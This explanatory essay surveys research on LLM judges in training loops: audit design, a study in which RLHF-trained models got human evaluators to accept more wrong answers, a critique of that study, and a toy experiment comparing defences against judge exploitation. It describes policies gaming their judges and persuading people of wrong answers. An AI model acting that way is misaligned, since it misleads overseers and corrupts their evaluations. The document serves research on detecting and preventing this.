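Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that changes to a judge's written criteria could preserve its agreement with human preferences on a benchmark while reducing it on other kinds of prompt. Checking a second benchmark did not always reveal the loss.

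An audit should sample the kinds of prompt on which the judge's verdicts will be used, and report results for each kind separately. If one kind makes up 10% of the wrong answers and its false-positive rate rises by 30 points, the overall rate rises by only 3 points, which an audit of 500 answers would probably miss. Splitting those 500 answers equally among five kinds of prompt leaves 100 for each, with a margin of error of up to 9.8 points, so a developer may have to concentrate labels on the kinds where an error would do the most harm.

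A judge that once passed an audit can also lose its value when developers use it to build their systems. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes this in search and question-answering systems, where a language model may rank documents or filter training data as well as grade the finished systems. Using the judge as a component improves results, even when people grade them. But once many developers use it, a high score increasingly reflects how closely a system follows the judge.

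The essay illustrates the circularity with BM25, a standard keyword method for ranking documents. If the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 gets a perfect score, whatever users think of the results. The usual safeguards, such as combining judges or varying their prompts, have a similar weakness because developers can build them into their systems too. The essay recommends checking the judge against new human judgements in every evaluation cycle, using the systems being tested at the time.

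New human judgements are the one signal that developers cannot embed in a system. Reward models already imitate people's past preferences, and policies learn to exploit the imitation. Collecting human labels after the policy has written its answers avoids that problem, but does not ensure that the labels are right.

### Human labels as an audit

A policy that learns to satisfy a judge may also become harder for people to assess. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 people experienced in reading and question answering and 10 students with programming experience. The readers saw a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own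 tests.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell the evaluators whether an output came from before or after training. To compare false-positive rates fairly, they used only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
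| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so less effort by the evaluators does not explain the result. When models trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often.

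In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how far these figures apply to ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage in the reading task. The policy received so little of it that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The policy therefore had no way to learn which answers were right and could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

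Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used full passages, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked it to reason. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then withheld the passage from the reward model and showed the policy only a fragment, as before, but kept the newer model and the prompts. The policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore do not fully explain the earlier fall, and the newer model or the prompts must have helped prevent another.

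The critique covers one of the three settings and does not repeat the human study. Chandna and colleagues also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off. But in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they doubt that such faults explain most of the effect in that task. That version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that the set-up is realistic because many companies shorten inputs to save computation and human raters seldom have time to check a long source.

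The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training would produce such persuasive models. The evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and an auditor could face a similarly persuasive policy, whatever the cause. But the size of the increase is a poor guide to how large it would be in other settings.

Errors that people and the judge share are especially damaging because they make the judge look better than it is. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that labellers mistake 30% of the wrong answers for correct ones, and that the judge accepts all of these too. The audit would measure a false-positive rate of 43% instead of 60%, and discrimination of 53 points instead of 35.

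More time and better access to evidence can reduce these errors. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the correct answers for the reading task. A developer could have experts recheck a random subset of the audit labels under similar conditions, and use the disagreements to estimate how many errors the quicker labellers missed. Wen and colleagues point out that casually looking at some outputs is a weaker safeguard, because a persuasive answer can mislead the developer too.

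### Forecasting drift from the first audit

The first audit can also provide a forecast against which to check later ones. Suppose that each round of training keeps only the answers the judge accepts, and that the policy learns to reproduce their average accuracy. The expected change in accuracy is then

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × discrimination / acceptance rate

This formula is a case of the Price equation, which population geneticists use to calculate how selection changes a trait's average. In the invented audit above, accuracy is 20%, discrimination is 35 points and acceptance is 67%, so the formula predicts a gain of 8.4 points in the first round. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, accuracy would reach 39% after two rounds and 71% after five.

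The same approach works for traits that the judge should ignore. If the judge keeps half the answers, a trait's average among the kept answers shifts by its standard deviation times its correlation with being kept. For example, if answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and length has a correlation of 0.4 with being kept, the kept answers average 220 words. A developer could see this pressure towards longer answers before training changed the policy.

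Real training follows such a forecast only roughly. Policies copy the accepted answers imperfectly, and both DPO and reinforcement learning also learn from answers that score badly. The judge's error rates also change as the policy's answers change, so a forecast that holds them fixed leaves out judge drift. If the forecast for the second round was 39% and the audit finds 25%, either the policy is learning poorly or the judge's verdicts have become less informative. Measuring the judge's new false-positive rate and discrimination helps to distinguish the two.

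## A small experiment that compares all four defences

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, May 2026) appears to be the only experiment so far that compares all four defences in the same training loop. Audits usually have to work from a sample, because nobody can label every answer a language model might write. Sarr avoided this problem by building a world with only 4,096 possible outputs, so a computer could score them all.

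### A world of 4,096 outputs

Each output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences. A fixed function, q*, assigns each sequence a true quality. The policy and the judge are both small recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. The policy gives each sequence a probability, and the judge gives it a score. Before the loop started, Sarr trained the judge until its scores partly agreed with q*.

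In the basic loop, the judge is updated on the policy's own outputs after every policy update. The write-up doesn't specify what labels the judge is trained on. If they simply favoured the policy's outputs over other sequences, the judge's scores for those outputs would rise by design.

Sarr tracked four quantities from round to round:

- True quality is the policy's average quality under q*, or the sum of p(y) × q*(y) over all sequences y, where p(y) is the policy's probability of producing y.
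- Perceived quality is the same average with the judge's scores in place of q*.
- Judge alignment is the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and q*. It compares two rankings, and equals 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.
- Entropy measures the policy's variety. It is zero if the policy always produces the same sequence and 12 bits if all 4,096 are equally likely.

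These calculations cover every sequence, so they have no sampling error. The results still depend on the random seed, which affects how training goes.

### The loop without a defence

Sarr ran the basic loop with five seeds. True quality rose sharply in the first round and then barely changed. Most runs levelled off at about the same quality, but one got stuck much lower. Judge alignment fell, most steeply at the start. By the third round the policy was producing almost the same output every time. The judge's scores for the policy's outputs rose throughout.

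Self-rewarding loops with language models have tended to stop improving after three or four rounds. Sarr suggests that the same process runs faster in a tiny world. That is possible, but a round in this experiment doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of language-model training, and a small network may stop improving for different reasons.

### Results for each defence

The table gives the final averages for the best setting of each method.

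| Condition | Settings tried | True quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Judge updates after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | Judge never updates | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Ensemble | Mean score of 3 or 5 judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge resets | Every 3 or 5 rounds | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Slower updates | Every 2, 5 or 10 policy updates (10 was best) | 1.912 | 0.674 |
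| Slower updates with correction | Every 1, 10 or 200 policy updates, with 5% or 10% of outputs held out (10 and 5% were best) | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| 10% anchor | Continuous correction towards q* | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Sarr does not report the quality of the best possible sequence, so these scores can only be compared with each other. The anchor raised quality by 0.620 over the undefended loop. Slower updates achieved about half of that gain, the ensemble and the resets about a quarter each, and freezing the judge almost none.

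The ensemble's alignment was barely higher than a single judge's. Its members started from different random weights, but they could still drift together if they all trained on the same policy's outputs. Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results for ensembles, but they kept their judges fixed, so they did not test for shared drift.

The reset judge finished with exactly the same alignment as the frozen one, 0.718, most likely because a reset had just restored the original judge when Sarr took the final measurement. If so, that score measures only the original judge and doesn't show how well the reset judge tracked quality between resets. Sarr also reset only the judge, whereas restarting the policy was the most robust option in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

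### Why a well-aligned judge was not enough

Freezing or resetting the judge left it at least as well aligned as slower updates did, but led to worse policies. Part of the reason may be how Sarr measured alignment. The correlation weights all 4,096 sequences equally, while the policy moves towards the few that the judge scores highest.

Suppose a judge ranks every sequence correctly, except that it puts one of middling quality first. Its alignment would still be 0.9996, but a policy that maximised its score would produce that middling sequence every time. Freezing the judge would make this mistake permanent. If the judge is updated occasionally, it may come to rank a different sequence first, and the policy may then switch to that sequence, which could be better or worse.

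The results are consistent with an intermediate update speed working best. Quality was 1.594 when the judge updated after every policy update, 1.912 when it updated after every tenth, and 1.610 when it never updated. The slow teacher in *Co-rewarding* likewise did better than both a frozen teacher and the current policy's vote. But Sarr's slower judge also made only a tenth as many updates, so it may have done better because its standard stayed fixed between updates or because its standard changed less overall.

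### Loss of variety as a separate cause

Sarr attributes the plateau partly to the policy's loss of variety. If a policy gives one sequence a probability of 99.9%, a batch of 64 outputs has a 6% chance of including any other. The policy then has almost no alternatives to learn from. The judge trains almost entirely on that one sequence, so its scores for the others can change without any evidence about them.

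Slower judge updates kept the policy varied for longer, which may have given it time to find better sequences. But the frozen judge also preserved more variety than the basic loop, with almost no gain in quality, so neither variety nor judge alignment alone can explain the results.

Sarr's earlier essay, *The Path Forward*, lists narrowing outputs and exploitation of the judge as separate explanations for why self-improvement stops, and suggests rewarding variety directly. The toy experiment didn't test such a reward, so we can't tell how much of the plateau came from the policy's loss of variety and how much from the judge. Adding the reward to the frozen-judge and 10% anchor conditions would help to separate the two causes.

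A policy can lose variety even when the rewards are correct. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes this in language models trained on rewards from automatic answer checks. Entropy often drops early in training and keeps falling towards zero, which limits further exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens in answers that score above average. Training makes those tokens more likely, which leaves less probability for the alternatives.

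Low entropy is still a poor measure of failure. The same study finds that the relationship between entropy and performance varies by task, and that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It also notes that varied solutions may use different mathematical strategies or just word one strategy differently. Developers who want to monitor variety in a language model therefore need to look at its answers and methods as well as its token probabilities.

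Narrowing can even look like improvement. Wang measured accuracy both by sampling answers from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most likely next token. After 50 steps of training against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points with sampling, but by only 3.5 points with the most likely tokens (95% interval −2.4 to 9.4). The policy had mostly learned to give its most likely answers more often, and policies trained on the answer key showed the same pattern at that stage. Sarr's measure of true quality is also an average over everything the policy might produce, so some of the first-round gain may have come from the policy concentrating on good sequences it was already likely to produce.

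### Rescuing bad runs and raising the best result

Sarr found that the ensemble raised the average only by eliminating the unusually bad run. The other runs still levelled off at about the same quality as before.

A rough calculation shows how much one run could matter. Suppose four of the five undefended runs ended at 1.747, the ensemble's average. For the overall average to be 1.594, the fifth must have ended at

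5 × 1.594 − 4 × 1.747 = 0.98

Rescuing that run would then account for the ensemble's whole gain, but not for all of the gain from slower updates, which averaged 1.912. A developer who can afford only one large training run might still value an ensemble because it could reduce the risk of a bad run, even if it doesn't improve good ones.

The same reconstruction gives a rough idea of the noise. Five runs with those results would have an average with a standard error of about 0.15. If several settings were equally good and each average had that much independent noise, choosing the best would overstate quality as follows:

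| Number of settings tried | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.19 |

Sarr tried two settings each for the ensemble and the resets, three for slower updates, and up to six for slower updates with correction. Adding the correction improved on slower updates alone by 0.065, which is about the advantage that three extra attempts would give by chance. Slower updates beat the ensemble and the resets by 0.14 to 0.17, which is more than extra attempts would usually give by chance, but this lead is still uncertain.

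These estimates assume a particular pattern of results. The noise would be smaller for a defence that prevented bad runs, or if the settings shared seeds. Sarr does not say how many seeds each defence had, and the summary table gives no margins of error.

### True labels in the correction step

Sarr calls the correction step, or "meta-correction", a toy version of Meta-Rewarding, but the two use different evidence. In Meta-Rewarding, the model compares its own verdicts, while Sarr's correction gives the judge the true quality of a random set of held-out outputs. If the 5% refers to all possible outputs, that is about 205 true labels.

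The correction is therefore an external anchor, and the row that includes it combines two of the four defences. Sarr groups the correction with the practical methods and treats the 10% anchor as an upper limit, because that condition gives the judge direct access to q* throughout training. The write-up does not explain what the 10% is a share of, so we cannot compare how much the two anchors help per label. The policy did much better with the better judge that the stronger anchor produced, so the plateau was not a limit of the policy or of the world.

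The held-out outputs also cover sequences that the policy has stopped producing, because Sarr drew them uniformly from the whole world. This advantage would be hard to reproduce with language, since almost every random string of words is nonsense. For language models, the outputs to label have to come from existing answers or from what the policy writes, and both leave gaps.

Sarr concludes that correction helps mainly when the judge also updates slowly. Testing this requires results from four setups: neither change, slower updates alone, correction alone, and both. Sarr tried correction with a judge that updated after every policy update, but the result is missing from the table. Sarr also changed the pace of correction and judge updates together, so the experiment does not show whether frequent correction would work with a slow judge.

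### The nearest comparison with language models

Sarr's blog listed no follow-up experiment by June 2026, and nobody else appears to have repeated the first one. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* has the closest test with language models. It included a frozen judge, an external anchor and the four-evaluator ensemble that failed late in training, but no resets or slower updates.

A judge that shared the policy's current weights gave about the same accuracy as a frozen copy of the starting model. Freezing made little difference in Sarr's world either, although the language model improved far more before it began to exploit its judge.

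The external anchor worked best. For some questions, the researchers put the correct answer in the judge's prompt. Accuracy stayed stable through extended training when they did this for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

The form of the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. The reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", and the training method did not rescale it within each group of answers. If the judge, without the correct answer, gives a right solution a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.90, their rewards differ by 0.05. If seeing the correct answer lowers the wrong solution's probability to 0.001, the rewards differ by 6.9, over 100 times as much. A few such questions could have as much influence on training as all the others. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the 1% figure may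 not carry over to judges that only accept or reject.

Updating a judge inside the loop does not always make it worse. *J-Zero* (2026) trains three roles together, which write tasks, answer them and judge the answers. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed set of preference tests, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain (3.70 points) in conversation. Alignment fell quickly in Sarr's world, but the two results measure different things because RM-Bench does not contain the policy's latest answers.

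### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test at a larger scale would use mathematics or programming problems with an answer key. The policy, unlike Wang's smaller one, must be able to get better at these problems when the key supplies the reward, because otherwise no defence could show a benefit.

The main experiment would need 13 conditions:

- Three reference conditions: an undefended loop, a frozen judge, and rewards from the answer key.
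- Each of the four defences alone.
- Each of the six possible pairs of defences.

The pairs would show whether two defences help more together than their separate gains would suggest. The extra benefit is

(gain from both) − (gain from the first alone) − (gain from the second alone)

A negative result would mean that the defences partly do the same job.

Every condition should have the same number of labels, so that an anchored judge doesn't do better just because it has more of them. With a budget of 1,000, for example, conditions without an external anchor could use all the labels to train the judge before the loop starts. The anchored conditions could use 500 at the start and keep 500 for the policy's later answers. The comparison would then show whether it helps to collect some of the labels during training.

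The conditions should also use the same amount of computation. The fairest comparison for an ensemble is therefore a single larger judge that uses as much computation, because comparing it with one small judge would make the ensemble look better than it is.

The experiment should test slower updates in two versions, one with occasional large updates and one with frequent small ones, to separate the effect of a stable standard from the effect of changing the judge less. Both versions should use the policy's current answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* found that stale data caused harm, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of update speed.

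Resets raise a similar problem if they also move the reference model in the KL penalty, as in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, because this weakens the penalty. A run with an equally weak penalty and no resets would show whether resetting adds anything beyond the weaker penalty.

The researchers would try the same number of settings for each defence, choose the best using one set of problems and seeds, and report results from new seeds. Before starting, they should write down the conditions, measures and stopping rules. Wang did this before each of the study's seven stages and reported every departure from the plan.

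Neither the judges nor the people choosing the settings should see the answers to the final test problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of judges that hear two models argue, points out that developers without true labels cannot identify the best moment to stop, and that training too long can be harmful. The researchers should therefore report accuracy throughout each run, along with the accuracy of the checkpoint a developer would pick using only that condition's label budget. Using the hidden test answers to pick the best checkpoint would make a defence that peaks and then collapses look as good as one that stays stable.

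At each checkpoint, they would also measure the judge's false-positive rate and discrimination on current answers, and how varied the policy's answers are. In two further conditions, they would add a reward for variety to the undefended loop and to the answer-key runs, to test how much narrowing matters with and without a faulty judge.

That makes 15 conditions, not counting the extra versions of slower updates and resets. If accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a 4-point difference between two conditions 80% of the time would take about ten runs per condition, or 150 in all. Starting with Sarr's toy world would take much less compute. Sarr has published the code and seeds, so other researchers could add the missing conditions and see whether slower updates still perform best.
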